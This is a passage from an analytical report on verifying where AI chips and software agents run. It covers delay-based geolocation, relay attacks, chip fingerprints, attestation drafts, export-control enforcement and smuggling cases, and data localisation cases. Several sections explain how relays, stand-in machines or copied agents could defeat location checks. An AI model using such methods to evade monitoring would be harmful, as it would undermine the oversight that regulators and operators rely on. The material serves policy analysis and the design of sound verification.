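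The cost seems manageable. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites estimates of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of landmarks, plus less than $1 million to develop the chips' built-in software. Developers have built a rudimentary prototype for Nvidia's H100 chips, Nvidia is working on its own version, and a bill in the US Congress would require location checks on exported AI chips. The method cannot follow a chip in transit or in a warehouse, because the chip has to be installed and online to reply. This is a problem for detecting smuggling but not for locating agents, which can run only on installed chips.

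Landmarks need protection too. Attackers could flood one with traffic or tamper with its clock. Avellar and Grunewald note that anyone who controls a landmark can falsify its measurements directly. Using many landmarks helps, and O'Gara and colleagues describe a protocol that still works when a certain share of them are compromised.

Counterparties could use timing as well. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019) describes one technique for checking where a website's visitor is and another for checking where its server is. A supplier could use the first to test the machine that runs the purchasing agent's harness, and the manufacturer could use the second to test the supplier's server before the agent sends it any data.

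### Stand-ins and relays

A landmark measures the distance to whatever machine answers it, which may not be the one running the computation. Suppose the manufacturer secretly moves its order system to Prague and leaves a small computer in Frankfurt. If that computer has a copy of the order system's secret key, it can sign each challenge immediately. The landmark will record 0.6 milliseconds, which correctly places the small computer in Frankfurt but doesn't locate the order system.

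If the key cannot leave the machine in Prague, the computer in Frankfurt has to forward every challenge there and wait for the signature. This is a relay attack. *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* lists contactless payment cards and wireless car keys among its other targets. Encryption does not stop a relay, because the relay passes on valid messages unchanged. Delay exposes it, because Prague is 410 km away and the detour adds at least 4.1 milliseconds over fibre. The reply then takes at least 4.7 milliseconds in total, which raises the landmark's limit to 470 km, so the reply no longer proves that the order system is in Germany.

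The proof therefore depends on a key that nobody can copy, which is hard to protect when the suspected cheat owns the machine. Nvidia's confidential-computing system stores an identity key in each chip. Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia did not design the system to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access. Such an attacker might extract the key with a focused ion beam or a laser microscope. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* putting the chip in an enclosure that wipes the key if anyone tampers with it. They believe some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security.

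### Fingerprints in place of keys

Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by its small manufacturing differences. In their test program, many processing units on the chip race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it varies between chips. A number called a seed determines which parts of the chip compete and how long each one waits. Each seed produces a different fingerprint on the same chip, so an owner cannot reuse an old answer when a new seed arrives. The verifier would need a set of fingerprints for every chip, recorded before the chip went on sale.

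Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 rented Nvidia H200 GPUs. Each chip ran it ten times with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. For each chip and seed, eight runs served as the registered record and two as later checks. A single check matched the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time. Using the better match from two checks raised accuracy to 100 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 98.5 to 100.

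The experiment tested only identity, and combining that test with a distance measurement will be hard because each run took about 2.9 seconds. If the running time varied by 1 per cent, or the owner made the chip 1 per cent faster, the difference of 29 milliseconds could hide a distance of 2,900 km. Tee and Happel recognise both dangers, and think that ruling out a faster or simulated version would probably take several rounds of attempts to break the scheme. They have not yet established whether fingerprints stay stable as chips age, travel or heat up, or whether the method can distinguish among far more than 24 chips.

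Alpay and Alpay use a different fingerprint, based on how long each part of a GPU takes to reach its memory. They argue that this would expose a proxy, because the proxy's chip would have the wrong fingerprint, but they did not test this. In the B200 run, their timing probes contacted an open port on the host, while a separate program measured the GPU. A relay in one country might therefore answer the probes while the genuine GPU produced its fingerprint in another.

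### A landmark beside the chip

*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing the landmark at the data centre. Each approved site would have a private 5G cell run by a licensed carrier, and each AI chip would have a 5G radio inside its package. Challenges would travel from the cell to the chip without passing through the owner's software.

The main difficulty is that honest replies take varying amounts of time, so the verifier has to set its cut-off late enough to accept the slow ones. A relay can then go undetected if the delay it adds fits between the fastest honest reply and the cut-off. Each millisecond of that gap allows for about 100 km of fibre. Rajaraman and colleagues set the cut-off so that one honest reply in a thousand would fail, and compared their design with one configuration of ordinary 5G.

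| Simulated result | Ordinary 5G | 5G CATS |
|---|---|---|
| Median round trip | 40.25 ms | 3.92 ms |
| Gap between fastest honest reply and cut-off | 39.28 ms | 2.60 ms |
| Estimated relay that the gap could hide | 3,928 km | 260 km |
| Relay length at which every reply failed | 2,000 km | 300 km |

Ordinary 5G performs badly because, in the simulation, the chip can transmit only once every 10 milliseconds. A reply that a relay has delayed by several milliseconds can often still go out in the same slot as an undelayed one, so the verifier can't detect the delay. 5G CATS uses a low-latency 5G service with a slot every 1.25 milliseconds.

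Shorter relays are harder to catch with a single challenge. The simulated system rejected 27 per cent of replies through a 150 km relay and 1 per cent through a 50 km relay. Rajaraman and colleagues therefore count failures and flag any chip with nine or more in its last 1,000 checks. On the simulated timings, this rule flagged none of 20 honest chips and all 20 behind a 100 km relay, after a median of 374 checks. A chip in Strasbourg, about 180 km from Frankfurt, might pass some checks but would probably be flagged before long.

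Each successful check also gives the chip a short lease to continue computing, and the chip pauses if the lease runs out before it passes another check. An earlier scheme would permanently erase the chip's key after a failed check. Under such a rule, 11 of the 20 honest chips would have shut down permanently within 1,000 checks.

All of these results come from simulations, in which Rajaraman and colleagues ran 1,000 checks in each of 20 cells. Every cell had one chip, 300 metres from the base station, with a clear line of sight and no other traffic. A busy cell could be slower, and two features missing from the simulator could make a real cell faster, so they do not claim that the figures are an upper or lower bound on real performance. They also describe a defence against fake base stations, in which the verifier compares the cell the chip reports with the carrier's records, but they did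 not simulate it. The scheme could not protect chips already in use, because the radio has to be inside the chip package.

### Combining location with software checks

A verifier checking an agent needs to know what software is running as well as where. The *Verifiable Proof of Environment Attestation Profile* combines both facts in one signed statement. It is an individual draft, which Krishnan and colleagues submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) on their own account and the IETF has not endorsed. Version 03 is dated 13 June 2026 and expires on 15 December. They asked a working group to adopt an earlier version, and the IETF's *RATS Agenda* lists a ten-minute slot for the proposal at the July 2026 meeting.

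A check on the purchasing agent's host would go as follows.

1. The relying party, such as the service that issues the agent's payment credential, creates a new random number. The verifier delivers it to the host.
2. The host's security chip records fingerprints of the start-up software and of a helper program that obtains credentials for whatever runs on the machine.
3. The helper collects a location from a satellite receiver or mobile modem. It can pass on the coordinates or supply a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that the position is inside the permitted zone without revealing it.
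4. The security chip signs a summary of the location, the helper's fingerprint, the time and the random number, along with the state of the start-up software. If anyone changes a part or swaps in an old one, the signature no longer matches.
5. The verifier checks the signature, compares the software with approved versions, and confirms that the statement is recent and the location is inside the zone. It then reports the result with a trust level.
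6. The relying party decides whether to issue the credential.

The helper is separate from the AI agent. Krishnan and colleagues leave the link between the helper and each program on the machine to companion proposals. A successful check under their draft alone would show that an approved helper was running in Frankfurt, but not which agent used the credential.

They suggest four trust levels as an illustration, and relying parties could set their own.

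| Trust level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Low | One unauthenticated satellite position with no support |
| Medium | Several satellite systems with checks for anomalies, or a carrier's network-derived location alone |
| High | Authenticated satellite signals, or medium-level satellite evidence plus a carrier's location |
| Highest | Authenticated satellite signals, an independent carrier location and checks for anomalies |

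Evidence from independent sources qualifies for a higher level, because an attacker would have to deceive the satellite receiver and the carrier at the same time. None of the levels yet includes reply delay, the one measurement that an owner cannot speed up. The draft allows timing evidence in principle but leaves the details to later work.

Krishnan and colleagues warn against trusting the signature too much. The security chip, called a TPM, "can faithfully seal whatever data the sensor provides," they write, even if the data is false. The signature proves that the reading passed through an approved machine, but not that the satellite signal was real. The draft also assumes that someone has checked the sensor by other means, such as an inventory. Their public demonstration software looks for a mobile or satellite location but can fall back on a configuration file, so the chip could sign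 coordinates that somebody typed in.

Cloud hosting raises a similar problem because a customer usually cannot attach an antenna to a rented server. Krishnan and colleagues expect the location to come typically from the provider's statement of its region. Hardware can protect that statement from later alteration, but the verifier still relies on the provider's word. Many operators rent the machines that run their agents, so the draft may offer them little more certainty about location than they have today.

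### From coordinates to a jurisdiction

An accurate position still has to be matched to a country, and the draft by Krishnan and colleagues does not specify how. A companion draft, *Geographic Attestation Results* (Richardson, 2026), defines a standard format for a verifier to report its conclusion, such as "Germany", but the verifier has to determine the country by other means.

Borders make it harder to prove where a computation is running. An earlier version by Richardson (2025) had a field for exclaves, which are parts of a country separated from the rest by foreign territory. It mentioned Nahwa, a village of the United Arab Emirates inside a piece of Oman that is itself surrounded by the Emirates. Richardson was unsure whether such cases mattered.

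For some legal duties, knowing which country a server is in is not enough. Büsingen is a German town surrounded by Switzerland. A server there would satisfy a "Germany only" rule, but the town belongs to the Swiss customs area and is outside the EU's value-added tax system. In disputed territory, even the country depends on who drew the map. A data centre in Crimea would be listed under Russia in a Russian database and under Ukraine in a Ukrainian one. A verifier that serves several governments may therefore need several maps and a rule for choosing among them.

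### The machine and the agent

Suppose the Frankfurt order system passes at the highest trust level and answers the nearest landmark in 0.6 milliseconds. The result covers the machine that runs the harness, but not the American model, the broker's agent or the order in Singapore. With the model provider's cooperation, a verifier could run the same test on the provider's machines and learn that they are in the United States. The verifier could not test the broker's machine without first identifying it.

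A server rarely moves between checks, but an operator can copy a software agent to another country in seconds. New checks on the Frankfurt machine would still succeed after the agent had moved. The verifier would notice only if the agent needed something that could not move with it, such as a credential whose key is locked inside the Frankfurt hardware. Even then, a copy elsewhere could do any work that did not require the credential.

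Proof of location is also weak evidence of who controls a computation. Krishnan and colleagues mention an Intel scheme that lets a remote party establish who physically possesses a machine. For a rented server, that would be the cloud company, not the agent's operator. Someone in a sanctioned country could rent a server in Frankfurt through an intermediary, run an agent on it and pass all of these tests without faking the server's location.

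## What have export controls shown about keeping technology in approved countries?

US export controls have not kept advanced AI chips out of China, even though the chips are physical objects with serial numbers and most of them come from one company, Nvidia. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. In 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*). Chips are a hard test of location rules because smugglers can gain billions of dollars, although inspectors can physically examine chips, unlike software agents.

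### How the law follows a chip

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item, the destination country, the user and the intended use. To sell a chip abroad, an exporter classifies it, looks up the rules for the destination and checks the buyer against several lists of restricted companies. A licence covers only the parties and destination that the exporter declared, so a licence to supply a bank in Riyadh does not permit delivery to a laboratory in Shenzhen or to another company in Riyadh.

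US export controls still apply after the sale. If a Malaysian firm lawfully buys a server with controlled chips and later sends it to China, US law treats this as a re-export that needs its own licence. Avellar and Grunewald quote the official US phrase for this, "the law follows the goods". BIS can fine a foreign reseller on its own authority, but the Justice Department needs an indictment to arrest one, and usually an extradition, which requires another government's cooperation.

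Control weakens with each resale because the original seller knows less about the buyer. Nvidia sells some chips directly, some to server builders such as Super Micro and Dell, and some through large distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald explain that, under the current rules, Nvidia and the server builders are responsible for what a reseller does later only if they have "knowledge" that it intends to divert the chips. Warning signs, such as an order that doesn't fit the buyer's business, trigger a duty to ask questions, and a company may not tell its sales staff to avoid the subject. But after two or three resales, Nvidia may see no warning signs, and tracing the chips further would require access to foreign companies' records.

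The rules on what can be sold to which countries also change. New rules in January 2026 opened the way for Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, but not its more advanced Blackwell chips, Newsday reported. According to Faisal, Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s, and a bill now before Congress would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. A fixed list of permitted countries built into a chip would soon have been out of date.

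### Smuggling routes and estimates

In a typical smuggling operation, Erich Grunewald told Transformer, a shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country buys and imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 that go straight into a data centre.

Nobody can count successful smuggling directly, so the available figures come from investigations of particular routes. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation which found that $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached China through Southeast Asian ports in three months of 2025. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would be about 25,000 chips. A single criminal case involves more than $1 billion.

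### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, an American server maker, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, Reuters). The men were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. Prosecutors allege that the servers, which contained H200 and B200 chips, went to a shell buyer in Southeast Asia and then to customers in China.

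According to Avellar and Grunewald's summary of the indictment, the conspirators also set up non-working replicas to pass inspections at the site where the servers were supposed to be, and gave them the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. During the inspection, one defendant pretended to be an assistant from the facility's local law firm. Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, adds that surveillance footage allegedly shows Sun and another man loosening stickers with a hair dryer and putting them on dummy servers.

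Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October to four charges, including conspiracy to violate export controls and obstruction of justice. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the allegations against him remain unproven. Patel reports that the court moved Liaw's trial from November to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena.

An inspector who only compares stickers with a list can be fooled by a dummy server. Avellar and Grunewald recommend switching the equipment on, looking for signs of tampering and confirming the identity of everyone who accompanies the inspection. Remote attestation would be a stronger check, because a dummy server cannot sign anything. An agent's name and registration number are also only labels, so checking them against a list has the same weakness as checking stickers.

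### Comparing ways to check

BIS has a small budget for this work and outdated technology. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the bureau in the 2027 fiscal year, which Avellar and Grunewald think would not be enough. They therefore favour checks that exporters or accredited private auditors could carry out, and rate ten that could be in place within about a year.

| Method | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | A way to defeat it |
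|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Not invasive | Forge the documents |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Stage replicas with copied labels |
| Fixed remote cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, during setup only | Replace the feed with AI-generated video |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | Generate false video in real time |
| Random requests to return chips | High | Relatively invasive | Move a serial number to another chip |
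| Measuring reply delays | High | Not invasive | Use private fibre or take over a landmark server |
| Stricter customer checks | Medium | Not invasive | Hide the owner behind several companies |
| Audits of those customer checks | Medium | Not invasive | Leave a customer out of the reports |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Low | Not invasive | Set up a front company in a plausible trade |
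| Audits of rented computing | Medium | Relatively invasive | Split the work among several providers |

A "high" rating means that state-linked buyers, companies hiding behind intermediaries and professional brokers would all find a method difficult to evade. The ratings are Avellar and Grunewald's judgement, not test results. The Super Micro allegations are a reason to be cautious about the rating for on-site inspection, which depends on inspectors doing much more than reading labels.

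With random return requests, BIS would choose serial numbers from a central registry and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. If a company had secretly diverted a tenth of its chips, a request for 20 would have an 88 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). If it had diverted only one in a hundred, the chance would be 18 per cent. The disruption should be modest, since a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips found that operators already replace about 0.45 per cent of them each year because of faults. The method has no equivalent for software, because an operator could hand over a copy and keep using the software.

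Delay measurement, which estimates the maximum distance between a chip and a trusted server, gets the best combination of ratings. But it misses chips in transit, which is when smuggling typically occurs, according to Transformer. A smuggler can also keep a chip from replying after installation. Honest owners may also have chips that don't reply because they are in storage or under repair, so a missing reply would be suspicious only if somebody kept a list of chips that should reply and followed up on the missing ones.

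Avellar and Grunewald would use delay checks for continuous monitoring and send inspectors when something looked wrong. They warn against relying only on inspections of declared sites, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency's failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency's early safeguards relied heavily on inspecting particular facilities, but it later began to consider everything it knew about a country's nuclear capabilities. An auditor who examined only the agents an operator chose to declare could miss undeclared ones in the same way.

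### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster were among the sponsors of a matching House bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the House bill unanimously in March 2026. The committee's version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Secretary up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad, compared with 180 days in the original bill.

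The mechanism would have to enable "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted", as far as practicable. It could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Rehman, who has no legal training, counts about four options, including periodic on-site audits and delay-based checks, and notes that Commerce would choose among them and that one would be enough. A law that its supporters describe as chip tracking could therefore lead only to scheduled visits. Rehman objects that "periodic" does not mean random, and that a company with advance notice could move evidence before the auditors arrived. The replicas in the Super Micro case suggest that it could also fake evidence.

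The passage Rehman quotes requires detecting diversion, but it does not require stopping the chip from working. Transformer likewise reported in 2025 that the bill did not require a kill switch, which lets someone disable a chip remotely. A chip that BIS found in a forbidden country would keep computing unless somebody seized it or cut off its support. The mechanism would therefore do less than a geofence, because it would only supply evidence for enforcement.

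The Chip Security Act's fate depends on the annual defence bill. In July lawmakers moved to add three export control measures to that bill, and Beijing objected (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed. A day later, Faisal reported that congressional leaders had agreed to include all three measures, including the Act, but that the text had yet to appear. Faisal describes the Act's requirement as "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that Commerce could still choose between the two.

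Industry groups opposed the bill from the start. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, a technology lobby group, called its tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a technical review before any legislation. A month later, Nvidia said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). This is a good argument against a kill switch but not against delay measurement, which only requires the chip to identify itself with a key it already holds.

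The commercial objection is harder to answer. Foreign governments and companies might distrust American chips that report their location and buy from Chinese competitors such as Huawei instead. Chinese authorities raised questions about the security of Nvidia's chips in 2025. How many customers would switch can only be predicted, but Transformer noted at the time that Huawei was far behind in quality and scale.

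### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia introduced its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025 as a free, optional tool for data centres. Avellar and Grunewald describe its location technology as a form of delay measurement that uses Nvidia's servers. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would make the tool compulsory for neoclouds (companies that buy GPUs mainly to rent them out) outside the United States. The tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and lets customers show BIS auditors which chips they have and where.

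The announcement gives no start date or list of covered models, and doesn't explain what will happen to operators that refuse, as Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out. The tool relies on reports that the chips sign. Nvidia supports these reports only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, so the tool doesn't cover the H200s in the Super Micro case.

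Voltgrid News also reports an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that delay measurement is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is more than enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but it may not be enough for Malaysia and Singapore, which are only about a kilometre apart across a strait.

Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, cites a report that neoclouds must now disclose their customers and each customer's capacity needs before they receive any chips. Nvidia can impose such terms because demand for its chips exceeds supply. Neoclouds that want the next generation have a strong reason to comply, but smugglers who already have the chips don't, unless they need Nvidia's support later.

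### A machine that locks when moved

Some makers of machine tools have gone further and built enforcement into the product. Governments control exports of the most precise computer-guided tools because these tools can shape parts for missiles and for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Manufacturers including Japan's DMG Mori fit a sensor that detects when somebody moves the machine. The machine then locks, and the owner needs the manufacturer's help to restart it, which gives the manufacturer a chance to ask where the machine is now.

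The sensor detects movement, not position, so false satellite signals and network addresses cannot defeat it. The lock suits a machine that weighs several tonnes, stays in one place for years and occasionally needs the maker's engineers, but it fails if someone bypasses the sensor or replaces the control software.

The same lock would be awkward for chips, which technicians routinely remove and replace. It would be even less effective for a software agent, because copying an agent abroad involves no physical movement that a sensor could detect.

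### Using a chip without moving it

A company in Shanghai can rent a Blackwell server in Malaysia, send it data over the internet and receive the results. The chip stays in its approved country, so every inspection and delay check will correctly find it there. According to Avellar and Grunewald, US export rules did not directly regulate such cloud access as of July 2026. BIS could attach conditions to chip licences and restrict Americans who knowingly helped to train models for certain military purposes.

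BIS closed part of this gap in November. Faisal reports that an interim rule, effective 19 November, requires a US licence when an overseas data centre supplies more than 12 million points of processing performance to firms headquartered in China. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027. US chip rules usually calculate these points by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit would be roughly 760 H200s if the new rule uses the same measure.

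*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the rule particularly concerns Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, but that Nvidia plans to apply it worldwide. Congress may also give BIS firmer legal authority. The Remote Access Security Act, a separate bill, would let the bureau regulate remote use of advanced chips when national security or foreign policy is at stake. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the three measures intended for the defence bill, also addresses remote access. Nvidia supports writing the new rules into law.

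A remote-access rule depends on identifying the customer, and location evidence is little help with that. A Chinese company could rent through a subsidiary or an intermediary in another country, much as smugglers buy chips through shell companies. Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing how much computing each customer receives, using the formula

total operations = peak speed × share of that speed used × seconds of use × number of chips.

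A customer who ran 1,000 H200s for 30 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed would perform about 10²⁴ operations. The provider could check that total against its billing records. But a customer could rent from several companies and stay below the limit at each, so the providers would also have to share information.

Limits of this size can catch a company that is training a large model, but they would miss the German manufacturer's purchasing agent, which needs only a small fraction of one server at a time. Avellar and Grunewald similarly note that some of the most worrying uses in weapons research may not need exceptional amounts of computing. A rule for agents would therefore have to depend on who is using the agent and what it does.

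### From chips to software

Under US export law, sending controlled source code to another country over the internet counts as an export. This is much harder to enforce for software than for chips, because copying a program leaves the original in place and nothing goes missing. The regulations also generally stop applying once someone publishes software openly, so an operator can generally download a published open-weight model without violating them.

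The conspirators in the Super Micro case allegedly had to build dummy servers for inspectors to find because the real ones were elsewhere. Someone could copy the purchasing agent abroad without needing a dummy, because an inspector would still find the original running in Frankfurt.

Remote use lets customers get around controls on where chips are, but it also keeps them dependent on the company that runs the model. An agent that uses a hosted model sends the provider a new request at every step, so the provider can cut off a customer in the middle of a task. By contrast, a chip that Nvidia sold two years ago keeps working after the company learns that the buyer lied, and Nvidia's main remedy is to refuse the next shipment.

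## What happened when governments required data to stay within their borders?

Governments have punished companies that openly kept data in the wrong country, but they have struggled to find hidden copies. Data, like software, can be copied abroad while the original stays in place. In three of the best-known enforcement cases (LinkedIn in Russia, Mastercard in India and TikTok in Ireland), regulators relied mainly on documents and on what the companies told them.

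### Three different duties

Data localisation is a legal duty to store or process certain data inside a country. It takes at least three forms. A state may require a company to keep a copy of the data in the country, usually so that the state's police and regulators can read it. It may require the company to process the data only in the country. Or it may require the company to prevent access from abroad, in which case an engineer in Beijing who opens a file on a server in Frankfurt breaks the rule even though the file hasn't moved.

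The German manufacturer's purchasing agent, which runs in Frankfurt but uses a model in the United States, shows how far apart these duties are.

| Duty | Does the American model break it? | What an inspector would need to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a copy at home | No, if the order records are also in Frankfurt | The copy exists and is complete |
| Process only at home | Yes, at the first step | No machine abroad handles the data |
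| Prevent access from abroad | Yes, because the provider's machines read the data | Nobody abroad can open the data |

An inspector can check that a domestic copy of the data exists by asking to see it. The other requirements are much harder to check because the inspector needs proof that something is not happening elsewhere.

Actual laws don't fit the table exactly. Russia's 2014 law originally let companies keep a second copy abroad as long as they first recorded the data in Russia. India's payments rule forbids lasting storage abroad, but the country's central bank said in 2019 that a company could process a payment elsewhere if it deleted the foreign copy within a day. The EU's GDPR does not require storage in Europe. It allows companies to transfer personal data to other countries under conditions meant to preserve the protection the data had in Europe.

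Cloud companies' product descriptions add to the confusion. They often promise data residency only for stored data, but Krishnan and colleagues define it as a requirement that covers both storage and processing.

### Russia blocks LinkedIn

The dispute with LinkedIn appears to have been the first major test of the Russian law, according to Elterman's *Why LinkedIn was banned in Russia*. On 4 August 2016, a Moscow district court granted a request from Roskomnadzor, the Russian data protection authority, to block the site. Hogan Lovells' *Moscow court upholds ruling to block LinkedIn in Russia* (2016) notes that LinkedIn's representatives did not attend that hearing. The Moscow City Court upheld the ruling on 10 November, and a week later Roskomnadzor ordered telecommunications companies to block access.

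Roskomnadzor, the Russian regulator, said it began investigating LinkedIn because of press stories about repeated leaks of personal data, according to The Moscow Times' *LinkedIn may be blocked in Russia* (2016). LinkedIn's lawyer complained about the regulator's lack of evidence and argued that the company's Irish unit, not its American parent, was responsible for data on users outside the United States (TASS's *Russia upholds ban on LinkedIn*, 2016). ITPro's *Russia has officially banned LinkedIn* quotes the regulator's spokesman as saying the block would go ahead because LinkedIn "failed to provide documents on moving personal databases to Russia".

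This approach works against a company that doesn't claim to comply, since nobody has to locate its servers. It would work less well against one that supplied convincing but false documents.

Enforcement was also uneven. Many people had thought the law unenforceable, and LinkedIn was far from the only company processing Russians' data abroad. Suvorova (2016), in *Russia Turns the Switch off on LinkedIn*, reported a common view that Roskomnadzor had singled out LinkedIn to gain bargaining power. Only about 5 million of LinkedIn's more than 400 million users were in Russia, so it could leave without losing many of them. In March 2017 Roskomnadzor said the company had refused to move the data, so the block had removed the service from Russia without getting the data stored there.

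### India restricts Mastercard

India imposed a narrower penalty and got a different result. On 6 April 2018 the Reserve Bank of India ordered payment companies to store their payment data only in India. The order covered full end-to-end transaction details, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. The Wire's *RBI lifts curbs on Mastercard over issuing new cards* (2022) reported that the bank wanted "unfettered supervisory access" to the data.

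On 14 July 2021 the Reserve Bank of India (2021) barred Mastercard from adding new domestic customers from 22 July. It said the company was still not complying despite "lapse of considerable time and adequate opportunities being given". Existing cards continued to work. The Reserve Bank of India (2022) lifted the bar on 16 June 2022, citing "satisfactory compliance".

The restrictions also hurt Mastercard's partners. RBL Bank was among the worst-affected lenders because most of its credit cards used the Mastercard network, according to BQ Prime's *RBI lifts restrictions on Mastercard in India*. The Reserve Bank imposed similar restrictions on American Express and Diners Club. Unlike LinkedIn, Mastercard had a large market to protect and could regain access to new customers by complying.

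The 2018 order required each company to submit a board-approved audit report from an auditor on a government-approved list. The company therefore paid for the evidence, although the central bank could reject it. An auditor can check whether an Indian database is complete by comparing it with a sample of transactions. To confirm that no copy remains abroad, the auditor has to examine foreign databases, backups and logs, or trust the company's list of them.

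### Ireland fines TikTok

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), TikTok's lead privacy regulator in the EU, opened an inquiry into the company's data transfers to China on 14 September 2021. It did so after learning from TikTok, during routine supervision, that employees in China could open data stored elsewhere, according to *The TikTok Decision* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox.

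TikTok argued that Chinese authorities had no lawful power to demand data stored outside China. The Data Protection Commission (2025) answered that remote access led to processing on computers in China. Data can therefore be transferred to a country without anyone storing a file there.

TikTok's own legal assessment listed Chinese laws, including those on counter-espionage and national intelligence, that fell short of European standards. The company relied on standard contract terms and technical safeguards to compensate. The DPC found that TikTok had failed to "verify, guarantee and demonstrate" that these measures did so. It also found that TikTok's 2021 privacy policy had not told users that their data went to China.

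On 2 May 2025, the Data Protection Commission (2025) announced that it had fined TikTok €530 million, with €485 million for the transfers and €45 million for the privacy policy. TikTok had six months to comply or suspend the transfers.

Throughout the inquiry, TikTok had said that it stored no European users' data in China. In April 2025, before the final decision, it told the DPC that it had discovered in February that some had been stored on servers there. The DPC had already sent a draft decision to its European counterparts on 21 February, so the final decision dealt only with remote access. In July the DPC opened a second inquiry, this time into the stored data and whether TikTok had met its duty to cooperate with the regulator (Data Protection Commission, *DPC announces inquiry into TikTok Technology Limited's transfers*, 2025).

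### The appeal

The High Court suspended the ban on the transfers in November 2025 while TikTok appealed, reasoning that the risk to users was limited and temporary but the damage to TikTok would be almost impossible to quantify. The Supreme Court kept the suspension in place in April 2026, RTÉ reported.

In its main judgment of 3 June in *Tiktok Technology Limited and Anor -v- Data Protection Commission* (Judge Mulcahy, 2026), the High Court upheld both findings that TikTok had broken the law. But it held that the Data Protection Commission (DPC) had wrongly refused to consider a third expert opinion on Chinese law, and had given no basis for concluding that TikTok's newer safeguards didn't justify a different remedy. According to Arthur Cox, the court therefore set aside the corrective orders and told the DPC to reconsider what they should be.

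Stanciuc (2026), in *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban*, reported that the ruling upheld TikTok's fine and let its data transfers to China continue while the regulator reconsidered the ban. On 30 June, the court also issued Mulcahy's separate judgment on administrative fines (2026). That day, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) said it would decide on fresh sanctions "in the coming period", according to The News International's *TikTok liability upheld while data transfer ban faces regulatory review* (2026).

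Large fines from Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) often remain unpaid for years because a court must confirm them first. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reported that by September 2026 the DPC had fined companies about €4.5 billion in total and received barely €20 million, less than half a per cent.

The judgment makes enforcement easier in one respect, because the court held that a regulator does not have to investigate a foreign country's laws itself. The company has to demonstrate that the data are protected, so the regulator can find a breach if the company's own assessment has a gap. A regulator can therefore win a case about foreign access without showing that anyone abroad accessed the data.

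### What could the DPC have seen without the admission?

The privacy policy, the contracts and TikTok's analysis of Chinese law were enough for the DPC to establish the breaches in its decision. The DPC could also demand records of who had opened which data. But these documents and records might not have revealed a stored copy that TikTok had left out of its answers. The inquiry had been running for more than three years when TikTok reported the copy, and nothing in the DPC's account suggests that it had found one itself.

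European law lets a data protection authority inspect a company's premises and equipment. But Irish inspectors cannot enter a data centre in China without China's consent. They could question engineers or compare system logs in Dublin, but they would need to know which systems to ask about, and a whistleblower might have helped them find out.

Outside testing has a similar limit. NCC Group's *Project Clover Data Collection Assessment Executive Summary* (2025) describes a test, commissioned by TikTok, of what data its apps collected and where they sent it. Such a test can identify the server that receives data from a phone, but not whether the company later copies that data to another of its data centres.

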